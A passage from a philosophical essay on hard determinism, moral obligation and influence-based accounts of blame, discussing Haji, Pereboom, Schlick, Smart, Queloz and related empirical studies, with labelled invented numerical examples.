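The first and fourth premises both contain the word "can", and the argument works only if the word means the same in both. Trakakis sets out three versions of "ought implies can" that Haji distinguishes. On the weakest version, a man can save a drowning child if he has the opportunity and the physical ability. A stronger version adds that success must not be strictly out of his control, as it would be if it were sheer luck. The strongest also requires him to know how to swim and to know that the child is drowning. None of these conditions explicitly involves the remote past or the laws of nature, although Haji thinks determinism takes away the opportunity.

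A different distinction matters for determinism, between a strong and a weak sense of "could have done otherwise". In the strong sense, Karl could have stayed at home only if he could have done so given exactly the same past and laws. In the weak sense, we may vary the past or the laws a little, as older compatibilists did when they asked what a person would have done if they had chosen differently. Determinism rules out the strong ability but not the weak one. Haji regards the weak reading as the most promising compatibilist reply to his argument.

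In a later book, *Obligation and Responsibility*, he attacks it, arguing that once we let the past vary, nothing stops the weak "can" from including merely general abilities, such as a sleeping cyclist's ability to ride a bicycle. A general ability is not enough for an obligation. If your car breaks down on the way to pick up a friend at the airport, you are no longer obliged to pick them up, although you still know how to drive. Pereboom (2024), in a review of the book, replies that compatibilists can agree that obligation requires a specific ability, and can use examples to find out how specific it must be.

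In his example, Mario, who speaks fluent Italian and English, is in an Italian restaurant in New York with a menu in both languages and a waiter from Italy. He orders in English, and his companion says, "You could have ordered in Italian!" This claim about a specific occasion seems true, but in a determined world it would be false if we held the past and the laws of nature fixed.

An incompatibilist may answer that the companion is speaking loosely or assuming that the world is not determined. But the example of the broken-down car also supports the weak reading. The breakdown excuses you because you would have failed to reach the airport however hard you tried. Karl faced no such obstacle to staying at home. The weak reading needs some refinement to deal with the woman who fears red sweets, but this doesn't affect Karl's case, since he had no phobia of staying at home.

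A hard determinist who adopts the weak reading has to explain why Karl does not deserve blame even though, on that reading, he could have stayed at home. Pereboom can appeal to the causes of the burglary. A hard determinist who thinks that desert requires alternatives has a harder task, because he must say that blame requires the strong ability while obligation requires only the weak one. Perhaps this is because blame hurts people, and telling them what they ought to do need not.

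Skeptics who do not rely on determinism cannot ignore the problem. Nelkin, in *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, points out that these skeptics usually deny that chance gives people any more control over their actions. If obligation requires the same kind of control as desert, obligation is also under threat in an undetermined world.

### Pereboom's two answers and Trakakis's

In 2001 Pereboom rejected Haji's second premise, which ties wrongness to obligation. He imagined telling a man that he ought not to abuse an animal, then learning that the man has a compulsion to do so that he cannot resist and could not have prevented. Pereboom thought we would withdraw the "ought" but still call the abuse wrong. Trakakis replies that the abuse would then be no more wrong than a shark attack. Haji, too, asks why wrongness should require less control than obligation when the two are the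 same kind of judgment.

Pereboom also argued that Haji's principles are no more certain than the beliefs they would overturn. Haji allows that acts in a determined world can be good, but he must deny that bringing about the greatest good is ever right. Pereboom would rather keep rightness and give up the link between wrongness and obligation. Trakakis thinks this argument has some force but ends in a stalemate, since both views have implications that are hard to accept.

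By 2014 Pereboom was concentrating on "ought" instead, and he distinguished two uses of the word. The first is to demand a particular action from a particular person, and he agreed that this use is in jeopardy if nobody can do otherwise. The second, which he calls the "ought" of axiological recommendation, is to recommend something as good. In this second sense, we can tell a husband who cannot control his abusive behaviour that he ought to refrain from it in future, provided that he may become able to and that telling him may help. In the 2024 review Pereboom grants that Haji's argument has "considerable force" and puts more weight on the weak reading of "can".

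Recommendations would serve a planner quite well, because planning is about what to do next. They are less suited to friendship. Nelkin argues that friends owe each other special help, and that two people who enjoy each other's company without owing each other this help are not really friends. Pereboom thinks friendship could have a near equivalent of these obligations.

Pereboom and Caruso add in *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism* that judgments of good and bad would survive even if judgments of right and wrong did not, and that they are arguably enough for moral practice. If a degenerative brain disease makes a man a serial killer, we can still say that his killings are bad. But Haji has tried to extend his argument to judgments of value. According to Pereboom's review of Haji's 2012 book *Reason's Debt to Freedom*, Haji argues that practical reasons and intrinsic value also depend on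 alternatives, but does not decide whether the alternatives must be of the strong kind. If they must, a starving man who cannot resist eating has no reason to eat. That is hard to believe, which is another reason to prefer the weak reading.

Trakakis is more optimistic than Pereboom. He claims that a hard determinist can keep all the central moral notions, including obligation and responsibility, by reconceiving them. If an act is wrong because of its foreseeable consequences, he says, it is wrong whether or not the agent could have refrained. Alternatively, a hard determinist could deny that "ought" implies "can", which would allow even for duties that do not depend on consequences.

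The first suggestion does not help much. Consequentialists usually call an act wrong because the agent could have done something better. If Karl could do nothing except break in, breaking in was the best thing he could do. Trakakis could compare the burglary with alternatives that Karl did not have, but "wrong" would then mean little more than "bad". Or he could say that Karl had alternatives in the weak sense, but then the weak "can" is enough to save the notion of wrongness, and a consequentialist need not reconceive it. His second suggestion avoids the problem, but it means telling people that they ought to do things they cannot do in any sense.

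### Calling the doctor

People sometimes draw a more drastic conclusion from determinism, that there is no point in doing anything. Cicero reports the ancient version, called the idle argument, in *On Fate*. If fate has settled that you will recover from your illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If fate has settled that you will not recover, calling a doctor will not change that. Fate has settled one or the other, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

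The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed that everything happens by fate, replied that fate settles some things together. It could not be fated that Laius would have a son whether or not he slept with a woman. In the same way, it may be fated both that you will call the doctor and that you will recover because you did. The mistake is to infer from the fact that you will recover that you would have recovered without the doctor.

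Determinism does not imply that an outcome will happen whatever a person decides. Elzein calls the mistake of thinking it does the "fatalist's fallacy". If the past has fixed that Ada will call an ambulance, it has done so through her thinking about her uncle and deciding to call.

### Choosing when the outcome is already fixed

Even if Ada's thinking makes a difference, a determinist may seem unable to deliberate without contradicting himself. Peter van Inwagen argued that anyone who deliberates between two actions shows by his behaviour that he believes he can do either, but a determinist believes he can do only one of them.

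Pereboom replies that both actions need only be open as far as the deliberator knows. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, adopts Pereboom's account, which has two conditions. The first, openness, requires that Ada not be certain that she will call the ambulance or that she won't, and that she not believe either action conflicts with anything she treats as settled. A determinist can meet this condition because he does not know enough about the past and the laws of nature to predict his own choice.

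The second condition is that Ada must believe that if she judged it best to call, she would normally call as a result, and likewise for walking away. Pereboom added this condition because of another of van Inwagen's examples, in which a man is in a room with two doors and knows that one of them is locked, but not which. He can deliberate about which handle to try, but apparently not about which door to leave by. The first condition does not explain this, because as far as he knows, either door may be the open one. The second does, because he does not believe that he would leave by the left-hand door if he judged it best.

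*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that Pereboom cannot explain why deliberation would be irrational in one case and appropriate in another. Whether or not his exact wording survives this objection, the locked room differs from an ordinary choice in a determined world. The locked door would stop the man after he had made up his mind. If Ada calls the ambulance, only her own decision has stopped her from walking away.

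Yishai Cohen has tried to use Pereboom's own method against him. He claims that someone who believes manipulators will determine whatever she does cannot deliberate rationally, then argues through four cases, like those of Professor Plum, that ordinary determinists cannot either. Caruso takes the hard line that McKenna took about Plum, and says that even the manipulated woman can deliberate rationally. He can still deny that Plum deserves blame, because he thinks deliberation and free will require people to be the source of their actions in different senses.

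Caruso also offers himself as an example. One morning he chose his clothes by considering the weather and the people he might meet, while believing in determinism throughout. This shows that people can deliberate while believing in determinism, but not that they are consistent when they do. John Martin Fischer gives a better example. Suppose there is a million dollars behind one door and a den of rattlesnakes behind another, and you know which is which. Nobody who came to believe in determinism would just wait to see which door he opened.

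### A council chooses between two school programmes

Suppose a council has money for one of two programmes in its poorest schools: reading lessons for seven-year-olds or evening clubs for teenagers. It hopes that fewer pupils will grow up to steal. In this invented example, 200 of every 1,000 pupils would later steal with the clubs, the same number as with no programme, and 150 would with the reading lessons. Suppose too that determinism is true, and that the past and the laws of nature have already fixed that the council will choose the reading lessons.

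The choice still makes a difference of 50 thieves in every 1,000 pupils. The councillors chose as they did because they had read and debated the evidence, and if it had favoured the clubs, they would have chosen the clubs. A councillor who said that the result was fixed anyway, so they might as well toss a coin, would be repeating the idle argument.

The council also needs evidence that separates the effect of the clubs from the effect of pupils' backgrounds. Suppose that 5 per cent of children from well-off streets later steal and 20 per cent of children from poor streets do, with or without a club. If four-fifths of the pupils at schools with clubs come from well-off streets, the rate there is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 per cent. If only one-fifth of the pupils at schools without clubs come from well-off streets, the rate there is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 17 per cent. The council's records would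 then show a lower rate of stealing at schools with clubs, even though the clubs had no effect.

An insurer could still use these records to predict thefts, but a planner needs to know what would happen if somebody changed the schools. The philosopher James Woodward analyses causation in terms of such changes. Roughly, clubs reduce theft if an intervention that affected theft only by providing clubs would reduce it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(theft | clubs) for the rate among pupils who happen to have clubs, and P(theft | do(clubs)) for the rate if someone provided them. In the example, the first is 8 per cent. If the two groups of schools have equally many pupils, the second is 12.5 per cent, and the theft rate would be the same if someone closed every club.

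The council could find this out by drawing lots to decide which schools get clubs first. In a determined world the draw has causes too, but they are unrelated to how rich the pupils' parents are, which is all the comparison requires.

Planning of this kind does not require determinism. The reading lessons might lower each poor child's chance of becoming a thief from 20 to 15 per cent and leave the rest to chance. The council could then expect about 50 fewer thieves per 1,000 poor pupils, though not exactly 50. Determinism would not be enough for planning either. If tiny, unmeasurable differences between classrooms reversed the effect of the lessons, the council could not base a plan on the lessons, even if the past fixed each result.

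### From "nobody deserves anything" to "do the most good"

Now suppose an official proposes something more effective than reading lessons. The council should take the six-year-olds who are most likely to become thieves away from their parents and bring them up in a boarding school. When the parents protest, the official replies that nobody deserves anything, so only results matter. Written out, his argument is:

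1. Nobody deserves anything.
2. If nobody deserves anything, only the consequences of an arrangement count for or against it.
3. Therefore the council should choose the arrangement with the best consequences.

Determinism might support the first premise, but it does not support the second, which is a claim about value. The second premise is false if anything besides desert can limit the pursuit of good results. The parents, for example, claim a right to bring up their children without claiming to have earned them. Karl's duty to compensate his neighbour does not rest on desert either. Haji quotes the legal philosopher Victor Tadros, who makes this point about such duties in general.

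John Rawls rejected both desert of this kind and utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that nobody deserves his natural talents or his starting place in society. But he also thought that people agreeing on principles without knowing what position they would occupy would refuse to let larger gains to some justify losses to others. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it. This gives the parents another objection, because they could reasonably reject a principle that lets officials take children away because of a forecast. Neither theory requires anybody to deserve anything in the basic sense.

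Haji's argument would be a problem for the parents, though. Nelkin observes that a right seems to involve duties on other people's part, so if determinism rules out duties, it may rule out rights too. She considers whether a right might require only that other people would have duties if they existed and could fulfil them. The last person on Earth, for example, would still have a right to life, although nobody would be left with a duty to respect it. As Nelkin says, this helps if our lack of obligations is merely a fact about our world, but not if the idea of the control that obligation requires is incoherent.

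Pereboom is inclined towards a theory of value that counts respect for rights among the good consequences. This gives some weight to rights, including the right of self-protection on which he and Caruso base their proposals for dealing with crime. But Nelkin notes that on such a theory it could be better to violate one right to prevent several other violations. Borrowing from Philippa Foot, she contrasts "don't shout" with "see to it that there is no shouting", which you might carry out by shouting. Burglary violates householders' rights, so the official could revive the case for his boarding school by showing that it would prevent enough burglaries.

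Even so, Haji's argument does not support the official. "The council should choose the arrangement with the best consequences" is also a claim about what someone ought to do. If Haji is right, a council that ignored the official would have done nothing wrong. If "can" is meant in its weak sense, the council may have a duty to prevent thefts and the parents may have a right to keep their children, and determinism does not settle which should take priority.

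## Blame as a way of influencing conduct

A council that pays for reading lessons tries to change what pupils do before any of them steals. Blame can also change conduct, though it comes after the wrong is done. Karl's neighbour might tell him angrily what it is like to lie on the floor with a broken hip, and his sister might stop speaking to him. If this makes him less likely to rob anyone else, perhaps blame needs no other justification.

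On an influence account of responsibility, we should hold people responsible because doing so improves their conduct or makes them better at responding to moral reasons. This attracts hard determinists because, although the causes of Karl's burglary may go back to before his birth, his neighbour's anger can be one of the causes of his next decision.

### Schlick on whom to punish

Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, gave the account its classic form in *Problems of Ethics* (1930). He thought the problem of free will came from a confusion about words. As Bonicalzi explains in *Free Will* (2024), Schlick distinguished the laws of a state, which compel people to act against their wishes, from the laws of nature, which only describe what happens. The laws of psychology did not force Karl through his neighbour's door, just as the laws of astronomy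 do not force the planets round the sun. On Schlick's view, Karl was free because nothing stopped him from doing what he wanted.

In *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* (1951), the Glasgow philosopher C. A. Campbell, a libertarian, reconstructed Schlick's account of responsibility in order to attack it. According to Campbell, Schlick thought that we ask who is responsible because we want to know whom to punish. Schlick regarded punishment as "an educative measure", which gives the wrongdoer a motive not to repeat the act and others a motive not to copy it. On this view, the responsible person is the one whose motives punishment can usefully change.

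This explains several ordinary excuses. If a gunman forces a cashier to open the safe, punishing the cashier would achieve nothing, because the motives that need to change are the gunman's. We don't punish people with severe mental illness if threats and promises have no effect on them. We also don't blame an offender's great-grandfather, whose vices may have run in the family, because nobody can work out how much he contributed and he usually can't be punished.

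Schlick also thought that responsibility needs causation. If Karl's choices had no causes, the prospect of prison could not affect them. Karl Popper complained that Schlick recognised nothing between complete determinism and pure chance. To work, a threat, like the reading lessons, only has to make theft less likely.

### Smart's two schoolboys

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart revived the account in a 1961 article. Jefferson (2018), in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, quotes his best-known example, in which two boys have neglected their homework. Tommy is too stupid to do it, and neither threats nor coaxing will help. The other boy is lazy, and a schoolmaster can get him to work by threatening him. Smart allowed that environment alone may determine whether the lazy boy does his homework, but the schoolmaster is part of that environment. A determinist can therefore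 accept a practical justification for holding the lazy boy responsible.

Smart separated grading people from judging them. A buyer can grade an apple as bruised without supposing that it could have been better in exactly the same conditions, and we can grade a person as lazy, cruel or generous in the same way. When we judge a person, we also suppose that he could have been different whatever his heredity and environment. Smart's example of judging was a rich man in nineteenth-century England who sees his failed rivals starving in the gutter and tells himself that they had the same opportunities he did. Smart thought this man confused as well as callous. He wanted people to keep grading one another but stop judging.

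Grading can probably get a boy to do his homework, mild as it may sound, because most people care how others grade them. A boy who hears the whole class agree that he is lazy will probably mind. If so, dispraise can hurt, and Smart needs to justify it by its effects, just as he justifies the schoolmaster's threats.

Patrick Nowell-Smith published a similar account after Schlick's and before Smart's. One of the Gifford Lectures, a Scottish series on religion and philosophy, describes this as the view that there is no moral value as such, only actions that praise, blame, reward and punishment can bring about or prevent.

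### Scott Alexander on disease

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea to illness in *Diseased thinking* (2010). He imagines Sandy, a very fat woman whose husband tells her to stop eating like a pig, while her doctor says that obesity is mainly genetic and recommends a pill or surgery. They seem to disagree about whether obesity is a disease. Alexander points out that a typical disease has several features, such as being biologically caused, involuntary, rare and treated with drugs. Cancer has all of these features and obesity has some. Once we know which of them obesity has, there is no further fact about whether it is "really" a disease.

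Alexander thinks people keep arguing about what counts as a disease because they use the word to decide who gets sympathy. They assume that free will causes some bad conduct and biology causes the rest, and that only the first kind deserves condemnation. A determinist believes that all conduct has biological causes, so he cannot sort people this way, but he can still ask which conditions respond to praise and criticism. Shouting at a cancer patient will not shrink the tumour, but telling a lazy man to work might cure his laziness. Alexander's rule is to condemn a condition if doing so reduces it enough to justify the hurt feelings, and otherwise to sympathise.

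Alexander calls this the view of "determinist consequentialists", and both words are needed. A consequentialist could think that the suffering of wicked people is itself a good result. Alexander rules this out by assuming that nobody's suffering is good in itself. As with the official and his boarding school, the moral part of the view does not come from determinism.

Alexander and Schlick would give similar advice about whom to blame, but they describe responsibility differently. Schlick, a compatibilist, thought responsibility has always meant being open to influence. Alexander denies that anyone is responsible in the sense most people have in mind, but keeps blame as a tool for influencing conduct. Hard determinists can adopt Alexander's version of the influence account without changing their beliefs about desert.

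Klampfer (2014), in *Consequentializing Moral Responsibility*, adds a practical reason for basing blame on its influence rather than on desert. To find out how much blame Karl deserves, we would have to separate what he contributed by his own effort from what he owed to his talents, upbringing and luck, and nobody knows how to do that. The effects of blame are hard to measure too, but we know what kind of evidence would help.

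### The rule in numbers

In its simplest form, the rule is to blame someone when doing so is expected to do more good than harm. In an invented example, a boy runs down the school corridor without looking, and there is a 40 per cent chance that he will knock over a smaller child and break her arm, a harm of 50 units. A teacher can give him an angry telling-off, which causes 5 units of distress and cuts the chance to 10 per cent. The expected harm falls from 0.4 × 50 = 20 units to 0.1 × 50 = 5. The telling-off prevents 15 units of expected harm and causes 5 units of distress, a net gain of 10.

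Suppose another boy is just as likely to knock the girl over, but because of an illness that makes him lose his balance. Telling him off still causes 5 units of distress but leaves the chance of an accident at 40 per cent, so the teacher should not blame him. With these figures, blame is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 10 percentage points.

The teacher should also consider her other options. If a quiet talk causes the first boy only 1 unit of distress and cuts the chance to 15 per cent, it prevents 12.5 units of harm, for a net gain of 11.5. The talk is then better than the telling-off, even though the telling-off also does more good than harm. Alexander allows for this when he says that whether we should condemn obesity depends partly on what other methods are available.

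### Blaming the wrong people

Under the rule, the ill boy escapes blame only if nobody else is watching. Suppose the teacher shouts at him in front of 20 classmates, and each becomes slightly more careful, so that their individual chance of causing such an accident falls from 10 to 9 per cent. This prevents 20 × 0.01 × 50 = 10 units of harm, and the telling-off has a net gain of 5. The rule now supports blaming the ill boy, although he is no more responsible than before. Schlick can hardly ignore the classmates, because he counted deterring other people among the purposes of punishment.

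Peter van Inwagen's counterexample to Smart is more serious. In it, the authorities jail a disabled man to prevent a lynching. Jailing him may have better results than anything else they could do, but it would be absurd to conclude that he is therefore morally responsible. An influence theorist could reply that the authorities are using him, not blaming him, since they do not expect prison to improve his conduct. This reply reserves the word "responsible" for people whom blame can improve, but it does not explain why the authorities should not jail him.

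Campbell had already argued that we can influence someone's conduct without holding them morally responsible for it, and that the reverse is also possible. If a dog steals its master's chops, punishment may well improve its behaviour, yet we do not hold the dog morally responsible. Campbell also imagines a sincere but muddle-headed man who endangers everyone by making great sacrifices for what he takes to be his duty. We might penalise him to make him stop without thinking him wicked.

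We also make allowances for people who grew up in terrible homes, although they may respond to punishment as readily as anyone else. A hard determinist can partly accept this objection. He agrees that a bad childhood reduces what someone deserves, and adds that a good childhood reduces it just as much. He may still want to know about the childhood, since it could affect which response is likely to work.

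The rule also permits methods that hardly anyone would call blame. The legal philosopher Herbert Morris objected that if reform is all that matters, we might as well give offenders an evil-tasting pill that makes them honest at once. In the corridor example, a harmless pill that cut the chance of an accident to zero would be better than any telling-off. Alexander sees nothing wrong with such a pill if the boy wants it. Under the rule as it stands, though, offering him the pill is no different from hiding it in his lunch. To explain the difference, an influence theorist has to appeal to the boy's rights or to the longer-term effects of letting teachers drug children in secret.

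### Blaming people nobody can influence

Campbell noticed that we blame the dead, though nobody can improve their motives. Bonicalzi defends Schlick by suggesting that he needed only the theoretical possibility of influence. On this reading, a dead murderer counts as responsible because punishment could have affected him at the time. Campbell had considered this reply and thought Schlick could not accept it, because the whole point of Schlick's theory was to control future conduct. The reply gives a reasonable account of who was responsible, but it doesn't explain why anyone should blame them now.

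Jefferson, in *Blaming the dead*, treats blame of the dead as a challenge to any theory on which blame aims at improving the wrongdoer. She gives two examples in the Blog of the APA's *Why We Blame the Dead* (2026). In the first, a widow is furious to discover that her husband cheated on her for years, and she wants him to recognise what he did to her, but he can't. In the second, the University of Edinburgh takes David Hume's name off a tower because of his racist remarks. Jefferson agrees with David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas that such blame is mainly a signal to the living.

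This gives people a reason to condemn Hume, but doing so resembles shouting at the ill boy for the benefit of his classmates. Jefferson accepts that Hume becomes a symbol, and says that his critics don't really care about his personal guilt. The widow does care about her husband's guilt, and she isn't signalling to anyone. An influence theorist could say that her anger comes from a disposition that usually does some good, since in most cases the husband is alive to hear it. That would justify the general habit, since her blame achieves nothing in this case.

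### Being responsible and being held responsible

Many critics think that influence accounts confuse whether someone is responsible with whether we should treat her as responsible. Neil Levy, whom Klampfer quotes, argues that we might have good reasons to treat someone as responsible when she is not. Conversely, it may be kinder to overlook a nervous guest's first tactless remark, even though she is responsible for it.

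Klampfer rejects the charge of confusion. He proposes that blaming someone is appropriate because of how blame is likely to affect her future behaviour, which is a fact about her. But this likely effect can change from one day to the next. If the guest gets drunk and will not remember any criticism in the morning, it would be strange to say she is no longer responsible for what she said at dinner. The account works better if responsibility depends on a lasting capacity to learn from criticism, and whether to criticise depends on the occasion.

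Jonathan Bennett objected instead that one can influence people without feeling anything. A teacher could work out that a show of anger would improve a careless boy, and put one on while feeling nothing. On Schlick's account, nothing would be missing. Yet the boy would probably feel cheated if he found out, because he had thought the teacher minded what he did. P. F. Strawson likewise thought that the usefulness of blame was the wrong sort of basis for it. He gave the name "reactive attitudes" to resentment, gratitude and similar responses to another's good or ill will.

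A hard determinist might not mind losing the anger, but the objection still matters to him. People are good at detecting a performance, and blame they recognise as a technique may not influence them.

### Justifying the practice instead of each act

Most recent influence theorists ask whether we are better off with the practice of blaming people, rather than trying to justify each act of blame by its results. Jefferson, for example, holds that our ways of holding people responsible are justified if, overall, they make us more moral than the alternatives would. A telling-off that fails can still be part of a good practice, and so can the widow's fury.

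A general practice can produce better results than case-by-case calculation, as another invented example shows. Out of 100 careless pupils, 80 would improve after a telling-off, with a net gain of 10 units each, and 20 would not, with a net loss of 5 units each. A teacher who tells them all off achieves 80 × 10 − 20 × 5 = 700 units. A second teacher tries to predict who will respond, but wrongly lets off 20 of the 80 and wrongly tells off 5 of the 20. She achieves 60 × 10 − 5 × 5 = 575 units. Unless her predictions improve, she would do better to follow the general practice of telling off every careless pupil.

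But if the first teacher is certain that a particular pupil will not respond, the numbers give her no reason to tell him off. She needs another reason, such as being fair to the others or keeping a practice that exceptions would weaken. The same difficulty arises with the disabled man. A general practice of jailing innocent people would frighten everybody, so a good practice forbids it, but the authorities may be sure that nobody will learn the truth about this one case.

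These theorists also have a more ambitious aim than Schlick or Smart. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Vargas argues that praise and blame are worth having because they cultivate a valuable kind of agency, the ability to recognise moral considerations and act on them. People often begin by following a norm to escape criticism, but in time they come to care about it and follow it when nobody is looking. Vargas, who thinks we should revise our ordinary idea of responsibility, defines who is responsible separately from this aim, by capacities that dogs and infants lack.

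*Beyond the Moral Influence Theory?* argues that Vargas's account is not really a departure from the older theory. He allows that a person can respond to moral considerations through a nagging feeling that she cannot explain, and without thinking of them as moral. A nihilist who gives to charity because she feels driven to help people would therefore count as responsive, which makes responsiveness to moral considerations look much like a disposition to behave well. Vargas can add that blaming the innocent is unjust even when it is useful, so we should not resent a criminal's children to put more pressure on him. But Schlick or Smart could have added the same restriction.

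The second criticism is right, since any influence theorist can borrow a principle of fairness from elsewhere, but the first goes too far. A boy who tortures kittens may learn that Tom dislikes it, and then do it only when Tom is out, without learning why it is wrong. Vargas can explain why that is a failure, unlike a theorist concerned only with how people behave under observation.

Victoria McGeer answers Bennett more directly. She and Philip Pettit argue that other people's reactions, real or imagined, support our ability to act on moral reasons, because we know we may have to justify ourselves. Karl may have been alone outside his neighbour's house, but he could still imagine what his sister would say. Such thoughts have force partly because people's anger is sincere. An influence theorist therefore has reason to want people to feel resentment and guilt, not just act them out. McGeer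 rejects Smart's version because she thinks it reduces blame to a crude deterrent.

Jefferson gives influence a larger role than Vargas does. In her view, someone is a responsible agent if being held responsible can develop or maintain his moral agency. Responsibility therefore comes in degrees, and children have some of it, which is why we blame them more gently than adults. If holding an adult responsible could never improve him, he would not be responsible at all. A hard determinist can accept this more easily than most, even though it may seem to let off the worst people, because he doesn't think being responsible makes anyone deserve to suffer. He can still say that such a person is cruel and dangerous.

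Jefferson also worries about blaming people who are not responsible in order to improve others, but she argues that this doesn't work in practice. Her argument is plausible for the ill boy's classmates, who may learn only that the teacher is unfair. It is less reassuring in the disabled man's case, because the authorities want to stop a lynching, not to improve anyone's moral agency.

Miller defends the older approach and applies consequentialism to each act of blame. He separates whether we should blame someone from whether that person is responsible, which he thinks depends on whether the person can be influenced. He can therefore say that the disabled man is not responsible, whatever the authorities ought to do with him. This view is consistent, and it removes the worry that our interest in good results will distort our judgments of responsibility. However, Miller must either accept that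 we should sometimes blame innocent people or show that doing so never has the best results.

### Can blame work if only its effects justify it?

In *The self-effacing functionality of blame*, Queloz (2020) accepts that blame is useful but denies that its usefulness justifies it. His three-step argument leads to a conclusion about the whole community.

1. Blame normally works only if the person who receives it thinks it justified. Otherwise it is mere browbeating, which may produce fear or resentment but not remorse.
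2. It succeeds only if he comes to care about the moral reason that he had ignored.
3. Once he cares about that reason, he will see it as justifying the blame, so he no longer thinks that usefulness alone justifies it.
4. Therefore blame can work only among people who think that something other than its effects justifies it.

The person who blames could be a hypocrite. Karl's sister might care nothing about burglary and tell him off only because society runs better if people respect one another's homes. But Karl cannot take the same view of himself. If he still doesn't care about his neighbour, the telling-off has not worked, so its success cannot yet justify it. If he does care, he already has another reason to think he was at fault. Queloz says the thought of blame's usefulness always comes too early or too late for the person blamed.

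He also thinks the newer theories undermine themselves when people reflect on them. Suppose everyone believed that blame is justified only by its effects, and that it has these effects only because people think wrongdoers merit it. The belief that Karl merits blame would then look like a useful pretence. People would find it harder to take seriously, and blame would stop working. Bernard Williams made the related objection that such a theory suits a society in which the people who understand the justification are not the people whose behaviour blame changes.

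McGeer's answer, borrowed from Pettit, is that we should ordinarily think about what the wrongdoer did and not about the effects of blame. We would consider those effects only when something warns us that the situation is abnormal, as a red light warns a driver. Jefferson compares McGeer's view to Peter Railton's consequentialist theory, on which people sometimes achieve the best results by not aiming at them. Queloz follows Williams in doubting that anyone can keep these two ways of thinking apart for long, because they have to fit into a single life.

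Queloz's solution is that the usefulness of blame explains why people developed it, while moral reasons justify it. This would reassure people who already believe in desert. It offers much less to a hard determinist, at least if the reasons why someone "merits" blame are reasons why he deserves it. If Queloz is right, a hard determinist who persuades everyone that nobody merits blame will have stopped blame from working, and cannot restore it by pointing out how useful it was.

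In *Working out how blame works*, Jefferson (2026) rejects Queloz's conclusion that a justification in terms of effects must always be separate from an explanation of what blame does. She thinks such an explanation could in principle show that blame has morally desirable effects, although no existing one is developed enough to do so. She also warns that the explanation might be unflattering. For example, people might blame one another partly to win allies or raise their own standing, which would hardly justify blame.

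Queloz's third step is the weakest. If blame has worked, Karl sees that the risk of hurting an old woman was a strong reason not to break in. But this is a reason against burglary, and it takes a further step to make it a reason why he merits blame. Suppose his sister shouts at him until he understands what he did, and a year later tells him that she doesn't believe anyone deserves anything and shouted only because she thought it might get through to him. Karl could well thank her. He would think that he had acted badly and that her anger was justified because it made him see this, but he wouldn't have to think that he deserved it.

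Queloz could reply that Karl would not have listened if he had known her reasons at the time. That may be true of some people, but it is a psychological claim that the three steps do not prove. Miranda Fricker's account makes it less likely. In *What's the Point of Blame* (2017), she argues that blame serves to bring the wrongdoer's moral understanding into line with the blamer's. An angry description of the broken hip might do this without mentioning desert. Pereboom's forward-looking blame depends on the same possibility.

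### Does blame improve people?

Influence theorists need blame to actually improve conduct, and the evidence is mixed. Ming-Te Wang and Sarah Kenny (2014), in *Longitudinal Links Between Fathers' and Mothers' Harsh Verbal Discipline and Adolescents' Conduct Problems and Depressive Symptoms*, followed 976 two-parent families. The more often parents shouted at, swore at or insulted their children at age 13, the more the children's conduct worsened over the following year. Bad conduct also led to more harsh verbal discipline, and the study was not an experiment. Even so, it gives reason to doubt Alexander's assumption that calling a lazy person a worthless bum might cure him.

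Milder disapproval has done better in the laboratory. Masclet, Noussair, Tucker and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, had people play a game in which everyone gained if all of them paid into a common fund, but each could make more money by keeping their share. In one version, players could send one another points that expressed disapproval and cost nobody anything. Contributions rose, at first about as much as when players could fine one another, though fines worked better over time. The players were strangers with little money at stake, so the result may not carry over to burglars, but it shows that disapproval can change conduct without a penalty.

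The wrongdoer's feelings also seem to matter. In *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez studied 476 jail inmates in the United States. Inmates prone to guilt, which concerns what one has done, were less likely to reoffend in the first year after release. Shame, which concerns what kind of person one is, had mixed effects. Inmates prone to shame tended to blame other people for their troubles, and those who did so were more likely to reoffend. Shame that did not lead to blaming others was associated with less reoffending.

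The inmates already differed in how readily they felt guilt, so this does not prove that making someone feel guilty will reform him. But it fits the idea that blame works best when it directs attention to the act and the person it hurt. On that view, telling Karl about the broken hip should work better than telling him that he is scum. A hard determinist most needs a comparison between blame that includes a claim about desert and an equally angry complaint that leaves it out, but none of the three studies made that comparison.

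## Responses to wrongdoing that could replace blame

Derk Pereboom has given the fullest account of how people could object to wrongdoing without claiming that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. An everyday wrong between friends is a good test of his account. Suppose Lena promises to look after Marc's small daughter on Friday afternoon so that he can go to a job interview. On Friday someone offers her a concert ticket, and she goes without ringing him. He misses the interview.

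### What blame does

When Marc blames Lena, he makes it clear that she did something wrong and that this was not just a mix-up. He protests and demands an explanation. He also protects himself, because she may be less likely to let him down again if he complains. If things go well, they repair their friendship and she becomes more reliable. But he may also want her to suffer simply because he thinks she deserves it.

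Only this last wish presupposes basic desert. Marc can demand an explanation from anyone who acts for reasons, and he can protect himself from an unreliable friend as he would from an unreliable car. Repair and reform concern the future. Calling the act wrong requires a standard that Lena failed to meet. Haji's argument about obligation challenges that standard, but not because the standard involves desert.

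So a hard determinist has reason to want most of what blame achieves. But people usually pursue these aims with resentment, and Pereboom thinks resentment typically includes the belief that the other person deserves to be hurt. If he is right, a hard determinist needs another way to achieve them. Whether to call it blame or pseudo-blame depends on what blame is, and Brink and Nelkin (2024) say philosophers have found it remarkably hard to agree on a definition. Some identify blame with a negative judgment of the person, which Marc can make without believing in desert. Others identify it with emotions such as resentment, and on that view anything Marc does without them is only a substitute.

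### Pereboom's moral protest

In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, Pereboom (2017) calls his own proposal "blame" and defines it as a moral protest against someone for conduct that the protester represents as immoral. The protester may be mistaken or even lying, as when a politician knowingly makes a false accusation against a rival. The act itself doesn't have to be wrong either, because people sometimes do the right thing for bad reasons.

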